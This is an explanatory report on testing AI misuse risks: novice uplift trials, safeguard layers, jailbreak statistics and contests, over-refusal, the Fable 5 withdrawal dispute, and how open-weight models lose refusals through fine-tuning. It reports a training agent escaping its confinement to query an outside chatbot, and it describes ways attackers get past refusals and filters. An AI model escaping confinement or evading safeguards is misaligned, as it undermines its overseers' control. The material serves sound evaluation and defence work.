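Active Site's result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people for predictions, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without a model and 27% with one. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. Forecasters also said that if a future trial found that models raised success from 5% to 25%, their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would only about double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently thought that much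 of the risk depends on things other than a novice's laboratory skill.

### Why better answers may not mean better lab work

The computer-based study and the Active Site trial used models of roughly the same generation, so the tasks probably explain most of the difference in results. In a written test, a novice can copy a model's answer without understanding it. Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so some participants would have done better if they had left more of the work to the model.

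In a laboratory, someone has to carry out a model's advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish a gain in knowledge from a gain in practical skill, which they call "real uplift". While designing their study, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

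Lack of manual skill is only part of the explanation. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues) reported what participants had asked the models and what they then did. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials for assembling DNA, and only 12 of them completed the task. But many had also requested wrong pieces of DNA, and their notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

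The people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, so the others might not have reached 41% even with the right materials. Still, wrong advice from the models clearly held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so repeating the trial with these models might show more uplift.

The measured effect also depends on which outcome is counted. Active Site's main result counted only people who had completed all three core tasks. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group had completed 21 of them. People with models also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such partial progress into success. However, the researchers devised the step-by-step analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker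 evidence than the planned comparison.

### A trial of hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and only half had AI tools. They attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of several linked challenges.

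On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects on completing an attack were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. The researchers think the models gave people some basic skills or the motivation to carry on. If so, models might also increase the number of people who attempt a real attack. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, so the trial measured the models' safeguards as well as their ability.

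Newer models had made the trial's results out of date by the time RAND published it in May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two models available in April. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Human participants had been given eight hours. The retest was not an uplift study, because it did not compare groups of people. But once an agent can do the whole task, a novice only needs to install it and ask, so the agent's own score becomes a better guide to uplift. This does not apply to biology while a person still has to do the physical work.

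### Objections to uplift studies

Many of these studies are too small to detect the effects that matter. A trial would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual significance level. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that small studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model. Such records can show how a model helps, as the participants' notebooks did in the Active Site trial, but not whether it doubles the risk. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small trial also does not prove that a model is safe.

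Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they choose a harmless substitute. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask how well companies' substitutes reflect the danger. In its trial, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into distinct tasks, which made it easier than a real project. Failure at the easier task suggests failure at the real one, but low uplift on the easier task doesn't suggest low uplift on the real one, because a model might help most with the parts that the trial left out, such as finding suppliers or setting up a laboratory.

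Volunteers also differ from attackers. Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks outside their sessions. A determined attacker could practise for a year, recruit a biologist or learn to use models better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that participants may not know they can upload photographs of their experiments to get help. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, despite four hours of training in using AI. But an attacker might lack a proper laboratory and would usually face the safeguards that Active Site had switched off. These differences bias the result in both directions, so nobody can simply adjust it upwards.

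Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the kind of people in the trial. The larger problem is that the laboratory trials recruited only novices, whereas many of the attackers in companies' threat reports already had relevant skills. A model might help experts more than novices, because experts start closer to success and are better at spotting its mistakes, but they might also need it less. OpenAI's 2024 study included experts, but only for written tasks.

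A trial's results can also be out of date by the time they are published. The evaluation organisation METR (2026), which helped run the Active Site trial, reports that four leading models came out during it. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. A developer could then tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial found more uplift than expected. This works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the developer still controls the model, which rules out models with open weights. Adding another model to a planned trial is fairly cheap, because most of the cost is fixed.

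### The argument over the baseline

A trial's result depends on what the people without the model are allowed to use. In one problem set, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them scored 53%, so the models' usual advantage disappeared. The researchers suspect this happened because nobody had to search for the paper, a task models are good at, though some refusals and a missing instruction also affected this test. A model could therefore appear to provide far more uplift when compared with a careless web search than with a well-chosen textbook.

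The baseline also changes over time. Active Site blocked the internet group from using every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries that search engines now show by default. This isolated the effect of AI as a whole, but many people no longer see an internet without AI. Anthropic argues for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which in 2025 it took to be the internet. For many people today, that alternative is an older chatbot.

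Those who favour a rising baseline point out that a company prevents little harm by withholding a model if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's chatbot. That is a good argument about a single release, but every developer can make it in turn. Suppose 2% of people succeed with the internet alone, and each of four successive models raises the success rate to 1.5 times the previous rate. No single release adds more than 3.4 percentage points, but about 10% of people succeed with the fourth model.

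Developers can avoid this trap by reporting both comparisons, as Anthropic did when it tested Opus 4 against both Google and earlier models. A company can use the comparison with older models to judge one release, while governments can use the comparison with a search engine without AI features to see how far the total risk has risen. When a company compares a new model with an older one, the older model should have whatever safeguards its real users face. But if the company removes the safeguards from only the new model, it will find a difference even if the two are equally capable.

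## Testing the safeguards

Once a trial or capability test shows that a model could help someone do serious harm, testers switch its safeguards back on and try to get past them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence of how well safeguards work across the many real uses of these models is limited, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

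### How the layers work together

When fraudsters ask a model for a telephone script, its training may lead it to refuse. If a cover story gets them past the refusal, a filter can still block their request or the model's answer. If the filter misses both, investigators may notice that the account produces such scripts all day and close it. Before any of this, a developer could restrict access, for instance by letting only verified companies connect the model to a telephone line. The fraudsters might then get a script but no automatic caller.

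| Safeguard | What it should do | What a test must show |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Make the model decline harmful requests | The model refuses disguised requests and still answers legitimate ones on the same subject |
| Filters | Block dangerous text even if the model complies | The filter catches answers from a model that has already complied, and blocks few harmless ones |
| Account monitoring | Find people who misuse the model over time | Staff notice misuse that testers have planted, and act before it could do much damage |
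| Restricted access | Keep some abilities for approved users | Impostors fail the checks, honest applicants pass, and a thief gains little from one stolen account |

If refusals stop 90% of the fraudsters' attempts and a filter stops 90% of the rest, 1% get through. But the filter may stop a smaller share of the attempts that get past the refusals, because a cover story that works on the model may also work on a filter trained with similar examples. If the filter stopped only half of those attempts, 5% would get through. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system as well as each part.

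Isabella Duan and colleagues reviewed current practice in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (GovAI, August 2026). They classed data filtering and later training as model-level safeguards, and monitoring and access control as deployment-level safeguards. They also counted evaluation before release as a safeguard because the results help a developer decide on what conditions to release the model and how to design the other safeguards, though this works only if someone acts on a bad result.

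OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a layered system of model training, confinement, blocking and monitoring. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on confinement and monitoring while a model is in training, because it cannot yet count on the model to behave. After release, when users may try to make the model do harm, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, filters and account investigations.

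Between these stages, OpenAI's employees use the model behind the same cyber and biology filters the public will get. This is a good way to learn whether the filters disrupt ordinary work, but a poor test of whether they stop a determined attacker, since few employees will be trying to build a weapon. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to a wider group, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and OpenAI has held models back when it needed more time to meet its standards.

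Companies downstream can add their own safeguards. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, mentions filters and user monitoring as options. The airline is well placed to use these because it can see each whole conversation.

### Deciding what the safeguards have to achieve

A red team cannot tell whether a safeguard has failed until someone has written down what it was for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps, here applied to the telephone fraud:

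1. State the requirement. A company's rules may forbid fraud, but a requirement has to be about the safeguards: they must prevent fraudsters from getting a working script. It should name the attackers the company has in mind, such as a small group without technical skill, and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop someone who already has access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep that person out. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time, for example by adding newly discovered cover stories to the filter's training data.
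3. Gather evidence. A red team can attack single components or the whole system, and testers can also use existing sets of prompts or automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of the evidence or check the developer's.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The developer writes a justification, lets relevant outsiders criticise it and, ideally, publishes a version without the sensitive details.

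Existing sets of prompts are cheap and let testers compare one version of a model with the next. But a developer can train a filter on the same or similar prompts, and attackers will reword prompts that fail. A good score on a fixed set is therefore weaker evidence that the safeguards work than if skilled people who were free to adapt had tried to get past them and failed.

The institute lets the developer make the final decision about whether its safeguards are enough. This is the same weakness as in the US draft guidelines, though the written requirement at least gives outsiders something to check. If a company promised only to stop unskilled fraudsters, it has not failed its own test when a professional intelligence service gets a script, but critics can argue that it should have promised more.

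### What a failed attack proves

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past a safeguard. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). With an afternoon of repeated attempts, someone could probably get past a safeguard that stops 99% of attacks.

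Testers face the reverse problem of estimating how high the true success rate could be when all their attempts have failed. If the true rate were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So after 300 failures, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts approximates this upper limit.

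| Failed attempts in the test | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of a break in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

To support a claim that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds, testers would need about three million failures in a row.

These calculations matter less when attacks succeed often. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time given ten attempts. The figure comes from a discussion of prompt injection, so it may not apply to a user who asks for harmful help directly. If the ten attempts were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success.

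### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts are seldom independent. Two safeguards might each let through 1% of attempts on average but fail in different ways. With the first, every prompt has a 1% chance of working each time someone sends it. With the second, one prompt in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of beating the first safeguard but only a 1% chance of beating the second. However, an attacker who finds a prompt that beats the second safeguard can keep using it and pass it on to thousands of people.

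Testers can fool themselves in the same way. If ten testers each try 30 wordings of one idea, in the worst case they learn little more from those 300 attempts than from ten. If ten independent attempts all fail, a true success rate of 26% is still plausible.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests in attacking them, has published figures that show how much success can vary between attackers. For one group of 26 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any model. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of breaking a model. Some of the people who broke none may have sent just a few messages. But those who succeeded averaged more than 130 breaks each, which suggests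 that they found methods that worked and reused them.

Gray Swan also publishes results for separate models from tests in which attackers seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The last column of the table is calculated assuming independence.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 29% |
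| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 47% |

The company keeps its test prompts private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but outsiders cannot easily check how dangerous the requests were. A break rate also does not measure how much an answer would have helped someone make a weapon.

The effort needed to break a safeguard may be a better measure than the rate of successful attacks. Testers can record how many hours a jailbreak took, what skills and money it required, how many kinds of harmful request it unlocked, and how long it worked before the developer stopped it. A jailbreak that takes an expert 40 hours and works for two days is a much smaller problem than one that takes a novice ten minutes and works for months. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example safety case that uses red teaming to estimate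 the effort an attacker would need, and then assesses how much misuse that effort would deter.

The cost of bypassing a safeguard falls to almost nothing for other attackers once somebody posts the method online. It also depends on who the attacker is, so an estimate means little without a threat model.

### Automated attacks and paid outsiders

Few companies can pay people to make 3,000 serious attempts after every update, but software can make the attempts instead. One program writes a prompt, another judges the model's answer, and the first uses the judgement to write a better prompt. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses an internal system to run automated attacks on its most advanced models before release. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the environments that confine its research models.

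The judge's errors can distort the results of such a test. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1%, so that 3,000 attempts produce three real breaks. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will add about 30 false ones. Someone then has to read all 33 flagged answers, and any real breaks the judge misses will go unread. An automated attacker may also spend most of its attempts on small variations of one idea, in which case the attempts are again not independent.

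Bounties pay outsiders to break a model's safeguards and attract people with more varied ideas. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. To win, participants had to use one method to make a model protected by a prototype filter answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests for Anthropic to offer it to customers.

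Anthropic then revised the filter to block fewer harmless requests and opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels within a week, one of them using a universal jailbreak. The 3,000 hours of testing had provided evidence about the prototype but could not show how the revised filter would perform, because Anthropic had changed the balance between security and usefulness.

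Gray Swan's contests, which have paid out more than $1 million in prizes, play a similar role for the industry as a whole. In the contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, participants attacked 24 models without knowing which was which. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Prize money can distort such results a little, since people who want to win will concentrate on the targets that pay best for the least work. Criminals may also look for the most profit for the least work, but that will not necessarily lead them to the same targets.

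### Scoring the request and the answer separately

Cybersecurity safeguards are especially hard to test because most people who ask about attacks are defending something. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI handles this. Graders first read only the prompt and score how harmful the request is, because they would otherwise judge the requester's intent by how dangerous the answer is.

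The graders then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, someone who gets only a description of a method has yet to program it and choose a victim, while someone who gets working code needs only the victim. Scale calls this "capability uplift", but it is a grader's estimate, not the result of a randomised trial.

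Together, the two scores determine how serious a finding is. If a user asks for help checking their own code and the model produces a working vulnerability scanner, Scale rates the finding as medium. If the user names a victim, the same scanner is a critical finding, and even a description of a method counts as a failure. The graders score each conversation as a whole, so they still count a tool as obtained if the user collects it in three harmless-looking pieces.

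In September 2026, Scale sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attack and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another model judged the answers and counted one as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts. The rate was below 16% for every closed model and below 1% for the best two.

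Scale sells this kind of testing to AI companies, other businesses and governments, so it has an interest in showing that models differ and that developers need to check theirs. That interest alone can't explain a gap as large as the one between 44% and 1%. But the test used only single-message prompts, whereas a real attacker can argue with the model, split up the task or have an agent write and run the code. Oathout and colleagues advise testing models as coding agents and having experts examine what the agents build. Even a rate just below 1% would mean up to 18 violations, and an attacker might need only one.

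A model can also get a low violation rate by refusing almost everything. One that declined all 1,849 prompts would have scored perfectly but been useless to a security team.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a legitimate request. Scale tests for it by writing four increasingly risky requests on the same topic and checking whether the model becomes more cautious. For a port scanner, a tool that finds which ports on a network accept connections, the four might range from a student's question about how scanners work to a request to scan a named hospital before locking its files. A model fails if it refuses all four or answers all four.

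Even when a filter is accurate, most of the requests it blocks can be legitimate. If 1,000 of a million security requests are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. About 91% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. A developer that closed an account after every block would mostly punish customers who had done nothing wrong. It would do better to treat a block as a reason to review the account.

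A small test can miss over-refusal, just as it can miss successful attacks. A developer that tries 300 harmless requests and sees no refusals cannot rule out an over-refusal rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 refusals per million honest requests. Developers can measure the rate more precisely on real traffic, but someone must then decide which of the blocked requests were honest, often without knowing who sent them.

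Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing to explain a port scanner protects no one, because an attacker can ask a more permissive model. This argument holds for port scanners, which are old and well documented, but it is less convincing for help that only the strongest models can give, since the more permissive model may not be able to provide it.

### Extra access for people the developer has checked

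Some developers already offer fuller access to people whose identity they have checked. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through its Daybreak programme. In August 2026 it added two tiers, Blue and Red, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model more willing to help authorised researchers find vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. For the life sciences, OpenAI offers approved researchers its Rosalind model.

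OpenAI presents both programmes as safeguards because they let it give strong abilities to experts but not to everyone. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 in a similar way.

A test of such a programme has to include the application process. Testers could apply with invented employers or borrowed credentials and count how many applications are approved. They could also take over an approved account, with its owner's agreement, and see how much they can do before anyone notices. The takeover test matters because the criminals in Anthropic's threat reports used stolen keys, and a key to a less restricted model would be worth more than an ordinary one.

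Access programmes can keep out legitimate users, which is their equivalent of over-refusal. A large bank's security team can easily prove who it is, but a rural hospital's only IT worker may struggle with the forms or the price. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. The subsidies help with the price, but to find out whether they reach the rural hospital, OpenAI would have to track who applies, who gets in and who gives up.

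### How quickly monitoring works

Filters act within seconds, but account monitoring may take days, so a test of monitoring has to measure how long detection takes. After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for customers who misuse it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. These agents and reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter that reads one conversation cannot do.

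OpenAI has published the timing of one incident, which involved one of its own agents rather than a customer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its confinement and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. The work stopped after 2.5 hours, so most of the delay came after detection. OpenAI now has a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, which must still come from a person or a program.

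How much harm the delay allows depends on the kind of misuse. An investigator who closes the scammers' account after two days may prevent most of their calls. But someone who needed only one answer about a dangerous virus would already have it by then. Developers therefore have more reason to block requests immediately, and to accept more over-refusal, when a single answer could do serious harm.

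### The Fable dispute

In June 2026 an argument over one jailbreak led to a model being withdrawn from all users. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public that spring because of its skill at cyberattacks. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, with filters for cybersecurity and other dangerous subjects.

Anthropic had prepared for attacks on the filters. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours on red teaming without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would find one, and it doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, so it aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and other jailbreaks narrow, and to catch successful ones through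 monitoring. To investigate them, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, and some objected.

Fable was available for three days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report describing how it had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies also called. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, without explaining the threat.

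At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from accessing either model. The company could not comply without switching the models off for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The two sides disagreed about what Amazon had found. Sources told Axios that the jailbreak gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Anthropic wrote that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

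Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and supported Anthropic's view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions a normal defender would ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. Her opinion carries weight because she knows the field and had read the report, though Anthropic had shown it to her.

By Anthropic's description, the marginal risk was close to zero because anyone could have got the same result elsewhere. Scale's scoring would count a request to repair code as defensive and fail the answer only if it contained working attack code. This may not even have been a jailbreak. The filters worked if Anthropic required them to keep people from gaining a wide range of attack skills, but failed if it required them to stop Fable from finding any vulnerability for an unverified user.

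The government's worry was still reasonable. Fable shares Mythos's abilities, and a demonstration on simple flaws does not show what else the method could find. Someone who asks a very capable model to fix a widely used program may get a list of serious flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Testers could have settled the question by trying the method on harder code and comparing Fable's results with GPT-5.5's. Results no better than GPT-5.5's would have supported Anthropic, while a list of serious new flaws would have supported the government.

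They also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the government had warned the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the problem as isolated when it could have paused access. But blocking requests to fix flawed code would also have denied help to the defenders Moussouris had in mind, and users were already complaining that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

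A well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny posted what he said was a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* explains that talking a model out of a refusal is different from defeating a separate filter that checks its output. A screenshot of a model agreeing to a forbidden request may show only that the model failed to refuse.

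Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new ones. The limits of testing support this warning, because no number of failed attacks can prove that a jailbreak does not exist. The administration did not intend to apply the standard to everyone. One official told Axios that no other model had yet reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the government first. Fable was back in use by July.

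## Open weights and modified models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every user in one evening because it had never published the weights. If it had, people could have kept running their own copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, points out that a developer who releases weights also permanently loses the chance to improve safeguards when people get around them.

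Someone who downloads a model gets the safeguards trained into its weights, such as refusals, but not the filters, account monitoring or access restrictions around it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, add that a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Someone who wants to exploit a flaw has a reason to keep the old version.

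Size still limits who can run the largest models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Most people would have to use a hosting company, which could watch for abuse, but a well-funded group could rent machines and run its own copy.

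### Removing safeguards on purpose

People who have a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this to gpt-oss, an open-weight model that the company had trained extensively to refuse such requests. After the further training, gpt-oss refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities.

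Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such tampering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that others could consistently undo the existing safeguards within several hundred steps of further training, each of which adjusts the weights once.

Removing refusals is not always malicious. In 2025 the search company Perplexity published an "uncensored" version of a DeepSeek model that had avoided topics politically sensitive in China.

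Attackers may not need to remove an open model's safeguards to use it for hacking. When AISI tested two leading open models in 2026, the safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again a few times.

### Losing safeguards by accident

A downstream developer can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on ordinary instruction data, and both models became more willing to answer harmful requests.

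Those models are now old, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several later studies with similar results and collects possible explanations. Refusal training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or only a small share of the weights. A model may also drift back towards what it learned in pretraining, which involved far more data. The effect also depends on which harmless examples are used. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers selected harmless examples that the model represented similarly to harmful ones, and found that training on them weakened the model's safety.

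A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning may still recognise them. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the difference between harmful and harmless requests can still be detected in the model's internal activity. If so, a developer may be able to repair the model by getting it to refuse the requests it already recognises as harmful, which should be easier than teaching it from scratch what is harmful.

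*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines 14 adapted models that people have published on Hugging Face. The researchers chose them from about 2,700 adaptations of four small open models. Some were adapted for ordinary uses, such as coding, while others had their refusals removed on purpose. An organisation that reuses such a model often doesn't know exactly how it was trained, so it has to do its own testing. All 14 models had only one to two billion weights, and the researchers favoured well-documented ones, so this sample can't show how much safety the largest models lose when adapted.

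Suppose the airline downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on thousands of conversations in which staff helped passengers, nearly always by doing what the passenger asked. The finished assistant may be better at changing seats but also more willing to give out a stranger's address, and the model's original developer would never know. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents free software for finding and repairing such damage, says the downstream developer who did the fine-tuning is best placed to fix it. The airline can check for damage by giving the model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning and comparing the answers. Repair is less certain when somebody else has altered the model, because the researchers based their advice on damage they had caused themselves.

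### Testing the worst version before release

Developers of open models used to estimate possible harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, although a determined attacker would alter it first. They therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared the retrained version with models that people could already use.

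OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but not build one. They played this attacker themselves, using the company's most effective training methods. They then asked whether the retrained model could reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create a known threat. The researchers also asked whether the release would add much to what existing models could do. Because a release is irreversible, OpenAI gave this marginal risk more weight than in its earlier decisions.

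For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High, and open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get from it with jailbreaks.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point higher on one, lower on three | Generally the most capable |
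| Four biology tests by SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing |
| Hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Retraining improved gpt-oss much more in biology than in hacking. Part of the gain in biology came from the model no longer refusing, but it had never refused the hacking tests. It mostly failed those for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

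OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI released both models. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models.

The comparison with open models probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it should, because the researchers did not retrain the other models. Other shortcomings could make it look safer. The training data was fairly small, the software tools were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack.

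Like any capability test, a worst-case test can go out of date, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. Worst-case tests are also expensive. A small company without OpenAI's training systems could run the same tests and find a much lower worst-case capability only because it was worse at simulating an attacker.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it that knowledge rather than just remove a refusal. Most leading laboratories already filter their training data to some extent, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). But unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also discards useful text.

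O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering works by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They first used a keyword search to flag documents containing at least two terms related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents used in pretraining. In another version, they also ran a small classifier model on some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

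The researchers tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version that did not show the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

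The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, a much tougher test than in earlier studies, but a state could use far more computing power.

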